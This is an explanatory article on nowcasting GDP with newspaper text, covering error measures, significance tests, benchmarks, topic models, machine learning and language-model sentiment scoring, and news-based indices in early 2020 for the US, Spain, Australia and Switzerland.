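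The third step handles the "ragged edge" of the data, where some series run to last month while others stop two or three months earlier. The Kalman filter replaces each missing value with the best prediction from the data available so far. It also estimates monthly GDP growth, which the data don't include, and makes the estimates consistent with the published quarterly figures.

News enters a nowcasting model as additional series. Van Dijk and de Winter add 4, 16 or 64 sentiment series, one for each topic in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Daily sentiment was so volatile that they first converted it to a six-month moving average. In the invented example, that average would stand at only −0.22 on 31 March, so smoothing would make daily data much less timely before it reached the model. The model uses the change in each series and rescales it, which corrects for the small size of the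 movement but not for the delay.

A factor model treats text like any other series. If news sentiment moves with the other 70 series, it helps mainly while those series are missing, and its influence shrinks as the official releases arrive. *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2023) combines the factor and MIDAS approaches by including common factors in a MIDAS regression.

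### Measuring the error

To compare models, forecasters make nowcasts for a run of past quarters and calculate the root mean squared forecast error, or RMSFE:

RMSFE = √(average of (actual growth − nowcast)²)

The relative RMSFE is a model's RMSFE divided by the benchmark's. A value of 0.90 means that the model's error is 10% smaller, and a value above 1 means that the benchmark is more accurate. The table uses invented data for four quarters, the last of which is a crisis.

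| Quarter | Actual growth (%) | Benchmark nowcast | Error | Squared error | Nowcast with text | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 1.00 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The benchmark's squared errors add up to 1.09, so its RMSFE is √(1.09/4) = 0.52. The model with text has an RMSFE of √(0.86/4) = 0.46. The relative RMSFE is 0.89, an 11% improvement, even though text made the nowcast worse in three of the four quarters. Without the crisis quarter, the relative RMSFE would be 1.56.

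Squaring is meant to give large errors this much influence, because missing a recession does more harm than being slightly wrong in a calm year. The effect is much larger in real data than in the table. Over 2016 to 2019, the benchmark for euro area growth in *Nowcasting and aggregation* had an RMSFE of 0.185 two months before the end of the quarter. Extending the sample to the end of 2022 raised it to 4.960, about 27 times as large. A relative RMSFE over the longer period mostly measures how the models did in a few quarters of the pandemic.

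### Could the difference be luck?

In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a standard test of whether two models forecast equally accurately. For each quarter, the forecaster subtracts one model's squared error from the other's. If the models are equally accurate, these differences should average about zero. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, with an adjustment if the differences are correlated across quarters. In a large sample, a value beyond about ±1.96 would occur 5% of the time if the models were equally accurate.

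In the invented table, the benchmark's squared error minus the text model's is −0.05, −0.03, −0.05 and 0.36. These differences average 0.0575 with a standard error of about 0.10, so the statistic is 0.57. The 11% improvement is therefore no evidence of a real difference between the models.

Babii and colleagues compared nowcasts from a MIDAS regression with those from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's dynamic factor model for 2002 to mid-2017, using the same data series for both. Two months before the quarter ended, the MIDAS regression's RMSFE was 0.74 times that of a simple model based on past GDP, and the New York Fed model's was 0.95 times. The Diebold–Mariano statistic comparing MIDAS with the New York Fed model was 2.48, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. By the end of the quarter, the ratios were 0.70 and 0.71 and the statistic was 0.08. The choice of method seems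 to matter most when data are scarce.

With few quarters of data, a significance test often fails to detect a real improvement. Van Dijk and de Winter had 69 quarters, so they also use a rule of thumb that counts a fall of at least 5% in the RMSFE as economically important. They report that some large gains are not statistically significant, while some tiny ones are.

Comparing two models is harder when one contains the other, as when a forecaster adds text to a benchmark. Even if text has no value, the larger model has to estimate a coefficient for it, and the estimation error makes its nowcasts slightly worse. Todd Clark and Kenneth West (2007) developed a test that corrects for this. The test can show that text contains useful information even when the larger model's nowcasts are no more accurate. That result is of interest to researchers, but a central bank that needs a nowcast cares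 about the actual error.

### Which benchmark?

The same index can look useful or useless depending on the model it has to beat. The weak test uses a benchmark that knows only past GDP:

GDP growth = a + b × previous quarter's growth + error

In March 2020 such a model had no data on the pandemic. Almost any current information about the economy should beat it, so beating it shows only that the index is related to activity.

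The strong test starts from a model that already has the other available data, such as factors, surveys and market prices, and adds text to it:

GDP growth = a + b × previous quarter's growth + c × factors, surveys and market prices + d × news sentiment + error

The marginal gain is how much the RMSFE falls when the sentiment term is added to this equation. An index that only repeats what the surveys contain provides no marginal gain.

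In *Making text count*, Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues tested 14 simple measures built from articles in three British newspapers, including word counts, dictionary scores and the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, against two benchmarks. The measures improved on forecasts from a model that used only past values of the variable being forecast. The stronger benchmark added two factors drawn from 33 series, including output, the labour market, house prices and business expectations. Against this benchmark the simple measures gave little or no gain, though machine-learning methods did better. The forecasts looked three to nine months ahead, so the result does not rule out a gain within the current quarter.

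Some researchers take extra steps to separate the contribution of text from that of other data. Bortoli, Combes and Renault (2018), in *Nowcasting GDP Growth by Reading Newspapers*, removed *Le Monde* articles that reported official French statistics, so that their index would not simply repeat those releases. Their stronger benchmark included a business climate indicator that summarises 26 survey series. *Forecasting with Economic News* (2022) selects control variables automatically, keeping any that help to predict either the target, such as GDP growth, or sentiment. Without the second condition, the procedure could leave out a variable that moves with the news, and its effect would be wrongly attributed to text.

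Human forecasts are a harder benchmark. Babii and colleagues built a model that could choose from 118 series, 76 of them measuring how much attention the *Wall Street Journal* gave to different topics. One month before the end of the quarter, its relative RMSFE was 0.67, not significantly different from the 0.64 for the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Professional forecasters read newspapers too, so their nowcasts probably contain some of the same information. *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, by Sun and de Bondt, uses European Central Bank staff projections as a benchmark, which also include human judgement, but its text comes from press releases about PMI surveys rather than from newspapers.

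### Using only what the forecaster had

A test on past data is meaningful only if the model uses just the data that were available on the date of each nowcast. In a pseudo-real-time test, the researcher takes today's data, deletes everything that statisticians had not yet published by that date, and re-estimates the model at each step using only earlier quarters. Van Dijk and de Winter make eight estimates for each quarter, each on the first of the month. For the second quarter, they make forecasts in January, February and March, nowcasts in April, May and June, and backcasts in July and August. Statistics Netherlands publishes its first figure about two weeks after the August backcast.

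News text has an advantage in nowcasting because official data are published late. When Babii and colleagues nowcast first-quarter growth at the end of February, their news series run up to that date, but the official monthly series stop in January. A test that ignored the delay would give the benchmark a month of data that was not yet available and understate the gain from text.

Even after late releases are deleted, the remaining data include later revisions. Van Dijk and de Winter downloaded their data in February 2021, so a nowcast for 2009 uses figures that statisticians had since revised. Newspaper articles stay as they were printed, so revised data probably favour the benchmark. Hindsight can favour the text index instead, for example if researchers chose the dictionary's words after the crisis they are testing on.

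A true real-time test uses data vintages, which are snapshots of each series as it stood on a particular date. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps monthly vintages for the United States, which preserve the first, second and third GDP estimates for each quarter (*Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, 2026). Vintages are harder to find elsewhere. *Nowcasting and aggregation* uses vintages for 19 euro area countries, but they begin in January 2015, which leaves only 16 quarters for testing before the pandemic.

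The researcher also has to decide which version of the GDP figure to judge the nowcast against. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) finds that statisticians revised 99% of American GDP figures at least once, and each figure about ten times on average. Some of these revisions reflect updates to the whole system of accounts rather than new information about the quarter.

The choice of which GDP estimate to score nowcasts against can change which model looks more accurate. The first two American estimates of growth for the first quarter of 2020 were −4.8% and −5.0%, so a nowcast of −4.7% would be closer than one of −5.1% to the first estimate but further from the second. Bortoli and colleagues see no obvious answer to which estimate is best to use. Later figures measure the economy better, which is what policymakers need, but in practice people judge a forecaster by the first published number. Babii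 and colleagues use the first estimate as their target, while van Dijk and de Winter use GDP as it stood in 2021, so the relative RMSFEs in the two papers are not directly comparable.

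## Do topic models, machine learning and language models extract more than word counts do?

Adding a simple word count to a model that already includes official data rarely improves its forecasts, as Turrell and colleagues found with their 14 measures. Either newspapers add little to the official data or word counts miss what they add. A dictionary score treats a gloomy article about fishing the same as a gloomy article about banks, gives each word a weight chosen in advance, and mostly ignores word order. Economists have tried four ways to recover the information that counting loses: sorting articles by topic, scoring only the words that describe the economy, estimating each word's weight from past data, and scoring whole sentences with a language model. All four need more computing than a count, and most are harder to explain.

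### Topic models

Two articles can use the same gloomy words but mean different things for GDP if one is about a football club's debts and the other about bank lending. A topic model separates them without anyone defining the subjects first. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) still describes it as widely used.

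In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. *Choosing News Topics to Explain Stock Market Returns* (2020) gives the example of one topic with high probabilities for "debt", "credit" and "rating" and another with high probabilities for "China", "Japan" and "Asia". Each article is a mixture of topics, such as 45% Asian markets, 30% debt markets and 25% other subjects. The model treats articles as if chance had written them:

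1. Draw a mixture of topics for the article.
2. For each word position, draw one topic from that mixture.
3. Draw a word from that topic's list.

Journalists don't write this way, but statisticians can use the printed words to estimate which topics and mixtures of topics probably produced them.

Thorsrud (2016), in *Words are the new numbers*, did this by simulation for the daily Norwegian index. The program starts by giving every word in the archive a topic at random. It then goes through the words many times and draws a new topic for each one, with a probability proportional to:

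(other words in the article that have the topic) × (this word's share of all words that have the topic)

Small constants added to the counts keep any probability from being exactly zero. Suppose the word "bank" appears in an article where 30 other words belong to a monetary policy topic and 10 to a fishing topic. "Bank" makes up 2% of the monetary policy topic and, because trawlers work on fishing banks, 0.5% of the fishing topic. Multiplying each word count by the matching percentage gives 0.6 and 0.05, so the word goes to monetary policy with a probability of about 92%. In an article with two monetary policy words and 40 fishing words, it would go to fishing with a probability of about 83%. After thousands of passes, words that tend to occur in the same articles mostly end up in the same topic. The method ignores word order and tone.

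Thorsrud applied LDA to all 459,745 articles that *Dagens Næringsliv*, Norway's largest business newspaper, published from May 1988 to December 2014. Researchers have to set the number of topics in advance, and Thorsrud chose 80 because it fitted the articles better than smaller numbers did, though a larger number might have fitted better still. Thorsrud named each topic based on its most important words. The topics include monetary policy, retail, oil production, fishing and the Nordic countries.

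### From topics to a daily Norwegian index

LDA shows how much the paper wrote about a subject but not whether the news was good. Thorsrud first treated each day's paper as a single document and estimated each topic's share of it. For each topic, he then found the article that the topic described best and used a dictionary to score its tone:

signed topic value = topic's share of the day's news × (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words in the topic's best-matching article

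If monetary policy takes up 3% of the day's paper, and the article that best matches the topic has two positive and six negative words out of 400, the tone is −0.01 and the signed value is −0.0003. If the article had four positive and four negative words, the value would be zero no matter how much of the paper covered monetary policy.

This is a crude measure of tone. Thorsrud's word list, adapted from the Harvard dictionary, has only 40 positive and 39 negative Norwegian words, and a single article determines the sign for a whole topic. Thorsrud reports trying other word counts and other ways of matching articles to topics, and keeping this method because it worked best. Averaging each series over the previous 60 days removes much of the noise but adds a delay.

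Thorsrud put the 20 topics most correlated with GDP growth into a factor model with a single factor, the daily state of the economy. The model treats daily GDP growth as unobserved, with only its sum for each quarter becoming known. Each topic's weight can change over time and drops to zero when it falls below an estimated threshold, so news about credit, for instance, might matter a lot in one decade and hardly at all in the next.

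The index follows Norwegian GDP closely, but that is weak evidence, because the model makes the daily values add up to each quarter's growth, apart from a measurement error. Thorsrud's main test was therefore whether the index could tell recessions from expansions, and it did so better and earlier than the usual indicators. In the recession of the early 2000s, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates gave no warning, and share prices didn't fall clearly until almost a quarter after the recession had begun. The newspaper index gave a more or less timely signal of that downturn and of two others. However, three recessions are a small sample, and the model had used GDP data from those same years to choose its topics and estimate their weights. Thorsrud attributes the gain to both the news and the changing weights, so the index does not show what topics alone would add.

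A topic-based index lets a forecaster see which subjects moved it. In Norway, the most informative topics on average were monetary and fiscal policy, the stock market and credit, and news about particular industries. Retriever, the company whose database supplied Thorsrud's articles, applies the same framework to a larger set of news sources in its *Financial News Index (FNI)*.

Turrell and colleagues left topic models out of their British tests because these models are hard to keep up to date. Re-estimating LDA every month takes a lot of computing, and the new topics may not match the old ones, so a forecaster can't be sure that this month's "credit" topic continues last month's series. Estimating the topics only once avoids this, but they become outdated. For example, a model estimated on articles up to 2014 would have no topic for lockdowns. Van Dijk and de Winter's Dutch study addresses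 the problem by letting the topics change over time.

### Scoring only the words about the economy

Many articles cover several subjects, and a single tone score mixes them together. In *Forecasting with Economic News*, Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan score only the words that are grammatically linked to a chosen term, such as "economy". A program called a parser works out which words in each sentence depend on which others. A second program starts at "economy", follows the links to the related verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and looks up their scores in a dictionary that rates words from −1 to 1.

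Their example is a 2016 *Wall Street Journal* sentence that includes the words "the U.S. economy is becoming more vulnerable to the global slowdown". The program links "economy" to "becoming", "becoming" to "vulnerable", and "vulnerable" to "more". The dictionary lists "vulnerable" as negative and "more" as positive, so in a plain count they would partly cancel out. Under the grammatical rules, "more" strengthens the word it modifies, so the sentence scores lower than "vulnerable" would alone. If a sentence contains a negation, the program reverses the sign.

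The Spanish and euro area indices described earlier use a simpler version of this idea, looking for direction words within five words of "economy". Distance is easy to measure, but this rule can count nearby words that describe something else and miss words that describe the economy from farther away in a long sentence.

Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan applied their method to 6.6 million articles published in six American newspapers from 1980 to 2019. They left out sports news and any passage mainly about another country. They built daily series for the economy, the financial sector, inflation, manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment. Each series is the sum of the day's sentence scores rather than their average, so it reflects the amount of coverage as well as its tone. The financial sector series fell to extreme lows in 2008–09 because newspapers wrote a lot about banks and most of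 the coverage was negative.

They then forecast four official series from 2002 to 2019, using the data vintages available on each date. The benchmark was demanding because it included past values of the series being forecast and three published indices that summarise the American economy and financial markets. One of these indices combines 85 monthly series, and another combines 105 financial series. The table gives the p-value for each kind of news sentiment, which is roughly the probability of seeing such an improvement if the sentiment series didn't help. The test covers all forecast horizons together.

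| News sentiment about | GDP | Industrial production | Payroll employment | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.65 | 0.83 | **0.01** | 0.80 |
| Financial sector | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.18 | **0.03** |
| Inflation | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Manufacturing | 0.99 | **0.04** | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Monetary policy | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Unemployment | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average of the six forecasts | 0.14 | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.02** |

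Three of the 24 tests in the first six rows have p-values below 0.05, and one or two would be normal by chance even if news sentiment were useless. The link between manufacturing news and industrial production makes sense, but news about inflation did not help to forecast inflation, and news about unemployment did not help to forecast employment, so a forecaster in 2002 would have found it hard to guess which series to use.

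The last row is more convincing, because averaging the six forecasts doesn't require picking the right subject. The average beat the benchmark for all three monthly variables, but none of the forecasts significantly improved on the benchmark for GDP. *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, a later paper by the same team, used European newspapers.

### Estimating the weight of each word

Supervised learning estimates a weight for each term instead of using a dictionary's fixed scores. An algorithm uses data on how often each term appeared in past months and what happened to GDP afterwards to find the weights that would have forecast GDP best.

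In 2022, Turrell and colleagues published the most thorough test of this on British news. They used economic, corporate and market news from the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Mail*, which differ in politics and readership. After removing duplicates and updated versions of the same story, they had 528,157 articles from January 1990 to January 2019, more than half of them from the *Guardian*.

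They counted 9,660 terms of up to three words each, more than the 8,800 mentioned in Thamotheram's 2020 review. The list combines several existing sentiment dictionaries with a dictionary of economic terms. It doesn't depend on the articles, and some of its terms never appear in them. A list of the words that were common in the whole archive would have been shorter and easier to use, but it would have included words that became common only because of the financial crisis, which a forecaster in 2006 could not have known to include.

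Each term becomes a monthly series. If 14 of the 280 articles that the *Daily Mail* runs in a typical month use "redundancies" once each, the value for that term is 0.05. The forecasting model is then:

growth h months ahead = f(last month's growth, two factors, 9,660 term frequencies)

Here h is 3, 6 or 9, and the two factors come from the stronger benchmark described earlier. Turrell and colleagues estimated f on the latest 36 months, made a forecast, then moved the window forward by one month and repeated the process. They did this separately for each newspaper and for nine targets, including GDP, unemployment, inflation, household consumption and business investment.

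An ordinary regression can't estimate thousands of coefficients from 36 observations, so they tried six machine-learning methods that can. The lasso sets most coefficients to zero, while ridge regression keeps them all but shrinks them. A neural network passes many weighted sums of the inputs through a simple non-linear function and combines the results, so the effect of one word can depend on which others appear with it.

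The 14 simple measures give a standard of comparison. Turrell and colleagues found that even the frequency of words beginning with "econom" improved forecasts from a benchmark model that used only past values of the target, probably because newspapers write more about the economy when it is in trouble. Counting the word "uncertain" did almost as well as more complicated Boolean counts of uncertainty. Once the benchmark included the two factors, dictionaries of financial terms did somewhat better than the other measures, perhaps because the factors come mostly from series on the real economy.

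The neural network beat both benchmarks. With text from the *Daily Mail*, it forecast GDP three months ahead with an RMSFE of 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a regression on past GDP, a reduction of a third. Few of the simple measures reduced the error by as much as 20% for any target. Against the factor model, the neural network's largest reductions were still about 30%. In the 2019 draft of the study, its improvement over the factor model was statistically significant at the 10% level in 36 of 81 combinations of newspaper, target and horizon. About four would be expected by chance, though the tests are not independent because they all cover the same financial crisis.

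Machine learning did not always help. The lasso performed about the same with and without text, which suggests that it gave the words no weight. The best methods were the neural network, ridge regression and support vector regression, which all spread small weights over many terms. This might mean that the information in the news is also spread across many terms. If so, a short word list would miss most of it.

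The main comparison sets a neural network with text against an ordinary regression without it, so the improvement could come from the algorithm rather than the text. Turrell and colleagues checked this by running the same algorithms without text, and the gain from text was even larger. They kept the ordinary regression as the main benchmark because forecasters use it, and because machine-learning methods may do no better than a regression when they have only a few inputs.

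Most of the gain from adding text came from 2008–09. When Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues plotted the difference in squared errors month by month, the model with text was far more accurate than the benchmark during the financial crisis and only slightly different in most other periods. In *Machine learning the news for better macroeconomic forecasting*, a summary for the Bank of England's blog, they welcome this result because forecasts matter most in a crisis. They suggest that journalists always report a gathering economic problem, whether or not any official series measures it.

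That explanation is plausible, but the study contains no data from the pandemic. The working paper came out on 22 May 2020, during the first lockdown, and its articles end in January 2019. Its evidence that text helps in times of stress comes from one recession, which began in the banking system and had been in the newspapers for a year before output fell. Because the network was estimated on a rolling window, forecasts made early in that crisis used weights from three years of almost uninterrupted growth. The network probably gained much of its advantage later, once the window included the first bad months. A shock that arrived in a few weeks would leave less time for the weights to adjust.

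The method also doesn't produce a single index to plot or publish, and its weights change every month. A central bank can use the forecast, but it can't easily explain to the public which news has changed it.

### Scoring whole sentences with language models

Word counts ignore word order, so "profits rose and unemployment fell" has the same counts as "unemployment rose and profits fell". A transformer model, a type of neural network, turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. It then recalculates each list several times, mixing in numbers from the other words in the sentence and giving more weight to those that matter most for that word's meaning. The final numbers for "eased" in "Fears of a severe recession eased last month" therefore depend on "fears" being what eased.

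FinBERT, which Araci released in 2019, is a version of BERT, a general transformer language model, with extra training on classifying the sentiment of financial sentences. It calculates the probabilities that a sentence is positive, neutral or negative, and labels the sentence with the most likely category.

BERT-type models usually accept at most 512 words or word parts at a time, which is too short for many articles. Mavillonio and colleagues therefore split each article into sentences, label them separately and combine the labels:

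article score = (positive sentences − negative sentences) ÷ all sentences

Suppose a 20-sentence article welcomes a fall in mortgage rates. If FinBERT labels seven sentences positive, two negative and 11 neutral, the score is (7 − 2) / 20 = 0.25. A dictionary that lists "drop" and "cut" as negative might well give the same article a score below zero. Once articles are scored, the method is the same as for a dictionary index.

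Splitting the article removes context, because the model labels each sentence without the one before it. "That is unlikely to last", for example, could be good or bad news depending on the previous sentence. Newer transformers can process longer documents, but Mavillonio and colleagues note that using one would mean training and checking a new financial sentiment model.

FinBERT and dictionary methods score articles differently, but the daily indices built from those scores are more alike. In the 2025 articles that Mavillonio and colleagues scored, the FinBERT score had a standard deviation of 0.24, against 0.06 for a dictionary score modelled on the San Francisco Fed's. They combined the FinBERT labels into daily indices in six ways, and these indices had an average same-day correlation of 0.90 with one another and 0.77 with the dictionary index. The dictionary index therefore accounts for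 roughly 60% of the daily variation in a typical FinBERT index, and the question for forecasting is whether the other 40% is related to the economy.

One year of data contains only four quarterly GDP figures, too few to show whether FinBERT scores nowcast GDP better than dictionary scores. The scores were instead compared with the judgements of human readers, and FinBERT came closer than the dictionaries. A score that matches readers' judgements should measure tone better, but it will improve a nowcast only if tone contains information that the other data lack.

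Chat models such as ChatGPT are transformers too, but they generate text instead of choosing from three labels. A forecaster writes a prompt, for example asking the model to rate what an article implies for current euro area growth on a scale from −100 to 100 and to reply with the number only. A program sends the prompt with each article, collects the numbers and averages them by day. This needs no labelled training sentences. The prompt can also name the subject, which replaces the grammatical rules in the American study, and current models can process a whole article at once. Sun and de Bondt used ChatGPT on press releases about PMI surveys, which are shorter and more uniform than newspapers.

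When forecasters prompt a language model to score articles, a small change in wording can change the scores, and the same prompt may return a different score the next time. The company that runs the model may also replace it, and then the forecaster has to score the whole archive again or accept a break in the series. Tests on old articles may be unreliable too, because the model may have learned from its training data what happened next.

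All these models are harder to interpret than a dictionary. If a dictionary index falls, anyone with the articles and the word list can work out how much each word contributed. With FinBERT, a researcher can list the sentences it labelled negative, but the reason for each label is hard to trace because it depends on millions of numerical weights. A chat model will explain its score on request, but the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at it. Mavillonio and colleagues also list higher computing costs and greater dependence on the training data as drawbacks.

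### What the gains depend on

The results of every study depend on the length of the sample, and even more on the number of recessions in it. *Forecasting with Economic News* covers 18 years, which gives 216 monthly figures for employment but only 72 quarterly figures for GDP. This may partly explain why the gains are significant for the monthly variables but not for GDP. In the full American sample from 1980 to 2019, sentiment about the economy and the financial sector helped to predict the mean of GDP growth, but no sentiment series predicted the median. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan think this may be because the extreme quarters of 2008–09 affect the mean much more than the median. They also found that news improved the forecasts only at times and added nothing for long periods.

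The choice of target variable also has a large effect. Turrell and colleagues found that the simple measures helped forecast output and its components but did little for indices of financial conditions. This is unsurprising, since financial markets react to the same news within minutes.

The benchmark depends on the forecast horizon, because more official data are available closer to the release date. In the American study, news sentiment predicted GDP mainly two to four quarters ahead. For the current quarter and the one just ended, the official monthly data had most of the predictive power. This weakens the case for using a daily news index for nowcasting, although the official data would have been of little use in the first weeks of a sudden collapse, before any data covering it had come out.

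The benchmark also differs between countries. Thorsrud points out that the United States is a special case because it publishes so many economic series at so many frequencies. A country with fewer monthly statistics has a weaker benchmark, so adding newspaper text may improve its forecasts more, even if the method is the same and the news is equally informative.

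## What did the indices show in the first months of 2020?

In early 2020, news-based indices for the United States, Spain and Australia began to fall before the monthly surveys of households or firms did. A Swiss indicator that mixes news with market prices moved before the country's lockdown. Economists published these results between April and August 2020, so the evidence about March was retrospective.

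| Country | When the news-based measure moved | When the survey showed the shock | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early January, faster in early March | 27 March | 6 April |
| Switzerland (news and market data) | Last week of February | No comparison by date | 14 May |
| Australia | Early March | End of March | June |
| Spain | 15 March | End of March | 14 August |

### United States: the letter of 6 April

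Buckman and colleagues compared the San Francisco Fed's news index, using data up to 31 March, with the University of Michigan's consumer survey. The news index dropped sharply from early January and fell faster in the first two weeks of March. The survey stayed high through February and then had its fourth-largest monthly fall since 1980. Over two months, the survey fell by about one standard deviation and the news index by a little over three.

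To see how much of the fall was due to the pandemic, they calculated the share of economics articles that contained "coronavirus" or "COVID-19". Such articles first appeared around 20 January and made up 95% of the total by late March. Sentiment fell as the share rose and then levelled off in late March as newspapers began to cover the government's stimulus legislation.

Buckman and colleagues attribute the first part of the fall, a temporary decline in the first half of January, to hostilities between the United States and Iran, which disrupted the oil market. The warning about the pandemic therefore dates from about 20 January, still more than seven weeks before the preliminary March survey.

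The American economy was not shrinking at that point either. Activity did not peak until February, so anyone who read the index as a measure of current output would have been too pessimistic for several weeks. The index was more useful as a warning about the spring, because newspapers were already covering the outbreak in China and its possible effects on American companies.

Buckman and colleagues suggested in their letter that the drop in news sentiment "may portend a steep decline in consumer spending". Benhabib and Spiegel had estimated a 2.3% fall in consumption per standard deviation of the survey, but nothing in the letter shows that a standard deviation of news sentiment has the same effect, so tripling their estimate to predict a fall of about 7% would not be justified. Buckman and colleagues did not make this calculation, and they warned that closures were also cutting spending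 on leisure and hospitality.

The official figures support that warning. In its first estimate for the second quarter of 2020, published on 30 July, the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that consumer spending on services had fallen at an annual rate of 43.5% and spending on goods at 11.3%. Worried households usually put off buying cars and furniture, but that spring they mostly cut spending on services that governments had shut down or that had become dangerous, such as restaurant meals and flights.

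### Spain: a news index against a survey

The Spanish study shows most clearly why a survey can miss a sudden shock. The European Commission's Economic Sentiment Indicator (ESI) combines five surveys, with weights of 40% for industry, 30% for services, 20% for consumers and 5% each for retail and construction. The Commission publishes it at the end of the month, using answers collected in the first three weeks. According to Aguilar and colleagues, the interviews with consumers, retailers and service companies ran from 2 to 12 March 2020, and those with industry and construction from 2 to 23 March. Spain locked down in the middle of the month, so at least 55% of the indicator, by weight, came from answers given before the lockdown. The Commission could not calculate an April figure for Italy because the strict lockdown there had stopped the survey.

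Aguilar and colleagues also suspect that survey answers drift over time. Spanish GDP grew by an average of 3.7% a year in 2000–07 and 2.6% in 2014–19, yet the ESI averaged 105.5 in the first period and 106.3 in the second. People may have come to regard slower growth as normal. Aguilar and colleagues argue that newspapers are less prone to this drift because their articles draw on expert opinion, though experts can get used to slow growth too.

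To compare the two indicators, they built two small models of Spanish GDP. Each contained GDP growth and one monthly series, either the ESI or their Daily Economic News Sentiment Indicator (DENSI). The models treat monthly GDP growth as unobserved and link it to the published quarterly figure with fixed weights:

quarterly growth = ⅓ × this month + ⅔ × last month + 1 × two months ago + ⅔ × three months ago + ⅓ × four months ago

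Here "this month" is the last month of the quarter. The weights come from comparing one quarter's average level with the previous quarter's. A fall in output during March therefore has a weight of one-third in first-quarter growth and two-thirds in second-quarter growth.

The model with the DENSI had an RMSFE of 0.137 percentage points, 20% lower than the 0.172 of the model with the ESI, and the difference was statistically significant. However, the nowcasts that Aguilar and colleagues plot run from 2013 to 2019, when growth was mostly steady, so the result is not evidence about the pandemic. The test also replaces the survey with the news instead of adding the news to the survey. It shows that the DENSI was the better single indicator in those years, but not how much the DENSI would help a forecaster who already has the ESI and the other monthly data.

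The pandemic evidence comes from a separate model that estimates the probability of a recession up to 12 months ahead. It uses the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates and either the ESI or the DENSI, with data from January 1997 to February 2020. Adding either indicator improved on interest rates alone at every horizon. The estimate could be updated every five days with the DENSI, but only at the end of the month with the ESI. With the DENSI, the estimated probability of a recession rose quickly from 15 March, reaching 100% for March 2020 and 65% for March 2021.

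A gain of two weeks is useful for a statistical model, but by 15 March everyone in Spain knew that the country was shutting down. Economists did not yet know how far GDP would fall. The first official estimate, published on 30 April, showed a fall of 5.2% in the first quarter, against the 4.4% that analysts expected (Carreño and Binnie, 2020, *Spain's ravaged economy suffers worst quarterly contraction on record*). Even that estimate was based on limited data, because most of the national statistics institute's indicators stopped in February, according to its release of the same day (INE, 2020, *Quarterly National Accounts of Spain*).

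The quarterly figure also does not show how fast output fell. BBVA Research's *Spain* (2020) calculated in May that a 5.2% fall was possible only if activity had dropped by 30–40% in the last two weeks of March. Two weeks are about 15% of a quarter, and 15% of 34% is a little over 5%. A recession probability of 100% is consistent with a drop of that size, but also with an ordinary recession. The presentation by Aguilar and colleagues gives no nowcast of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2020.

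It does give one for an earlier crisis. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, also in the middle of a month. The authors calculated what a model with the DENSI would have shown for Spanish growth in the third quarter of 2008 as each week's news came in:

| Date in 2008 | Estimate of third-quarter growth (%) |
|---|---|
| 31 August | 0.13 |
| 7 September | 0.09 |
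| 14 September | 0.06 |
| 30 September | 0.05 |
| 7 October | −0.05 |
| 14 October | −0.07 |

The first official figure was −0.24%. The estimate moved in the right direction every week and turned negative weeks before the official release, but even in mid-October it showed less than a third of the fall. It had also been declining for two weeks before Lehman failed, so the bankruptcy caused only part of the decline.

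The Banco de España (2021) later used the DENSI to examine its own forecasts. It reports that its forecasts of current-quarter growth missed by an average of 0.1 percentage points in 2016–19 and by a full point from the start of 2020, partly because it finished its June and December forecasts well before the quarter ended. In 2020 the DENSI improved after both cut-off dates, and growth turned out better than the bank had forecast. This suggests that the index moved with the economy during the first rebound. It is weaker evidence of how closely the size of its movements matched, because the bank rescaled the changes in the index to match the scale of its forecasting errors before comparing them. The bank also describes the index as tracking GDP "with noise".

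### Switzerland: news mixed with market prices

Burri and Kaufmann published the first version of their Swiss indicator on 14 May 2020. They call it a fever curve because it rises when the economy gets worse. It summarises 12 daily series from financial markets and newspapers. They put the code and daily updates online, so anyone could follow it from May.

Burri and Kaufmann's curve for the Swiss economy started to rise in the last week of February, when the Swiss authorities cancelled the first large events, and peaked in the first week of the lockdown. By 4 June it had fallen to a quarter of its peak. They attribute about half of the rise to foreign developments and conclude that the Swiss economy would have suffered even without Switzerland's own restrictions. That conclusion depends on their assumption that foreign events affect Switzerland but Swiss events don't affect other countries,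 which seems reasonable for a small country.

Their test against GDP was more demanding than a plot of the curve. Each time the government published a new GDP figure, they nowcast the current quarter using the average of the daily values so far and data as they stood on that date. This gave 70 nowcasts. They measured the errors against GDP as published in June 2020:

| Forecast of current-quarter GDP growth | RMSFE |
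|---|---|
| First official release, published about two months after the quarter's data were complete | 0.45 |
| Fever curve, all 12 series | 0.57 |
| Fever curve, market data only | 0.57 |
| KOF Economic Barometer, a monthly Swiss indicator | 0.60 |
| Fever curve, news only | 0.64 |
| Model using only past GDP | 0.70 |

The full curve was 18% more accurate than the model based on past GDP, a statistically significant difference. It was not significantly more accurate than the Barometer, and it did no better than past GDP for the following quarter. Adding news to the market data left the error unchanged at 0.57. Burri and Kaufmann explain that the news series are more volatile than the market data and respond less strongly in crises. The model filters out most of the noise in the news, so adding it did not make the forecasts worse.

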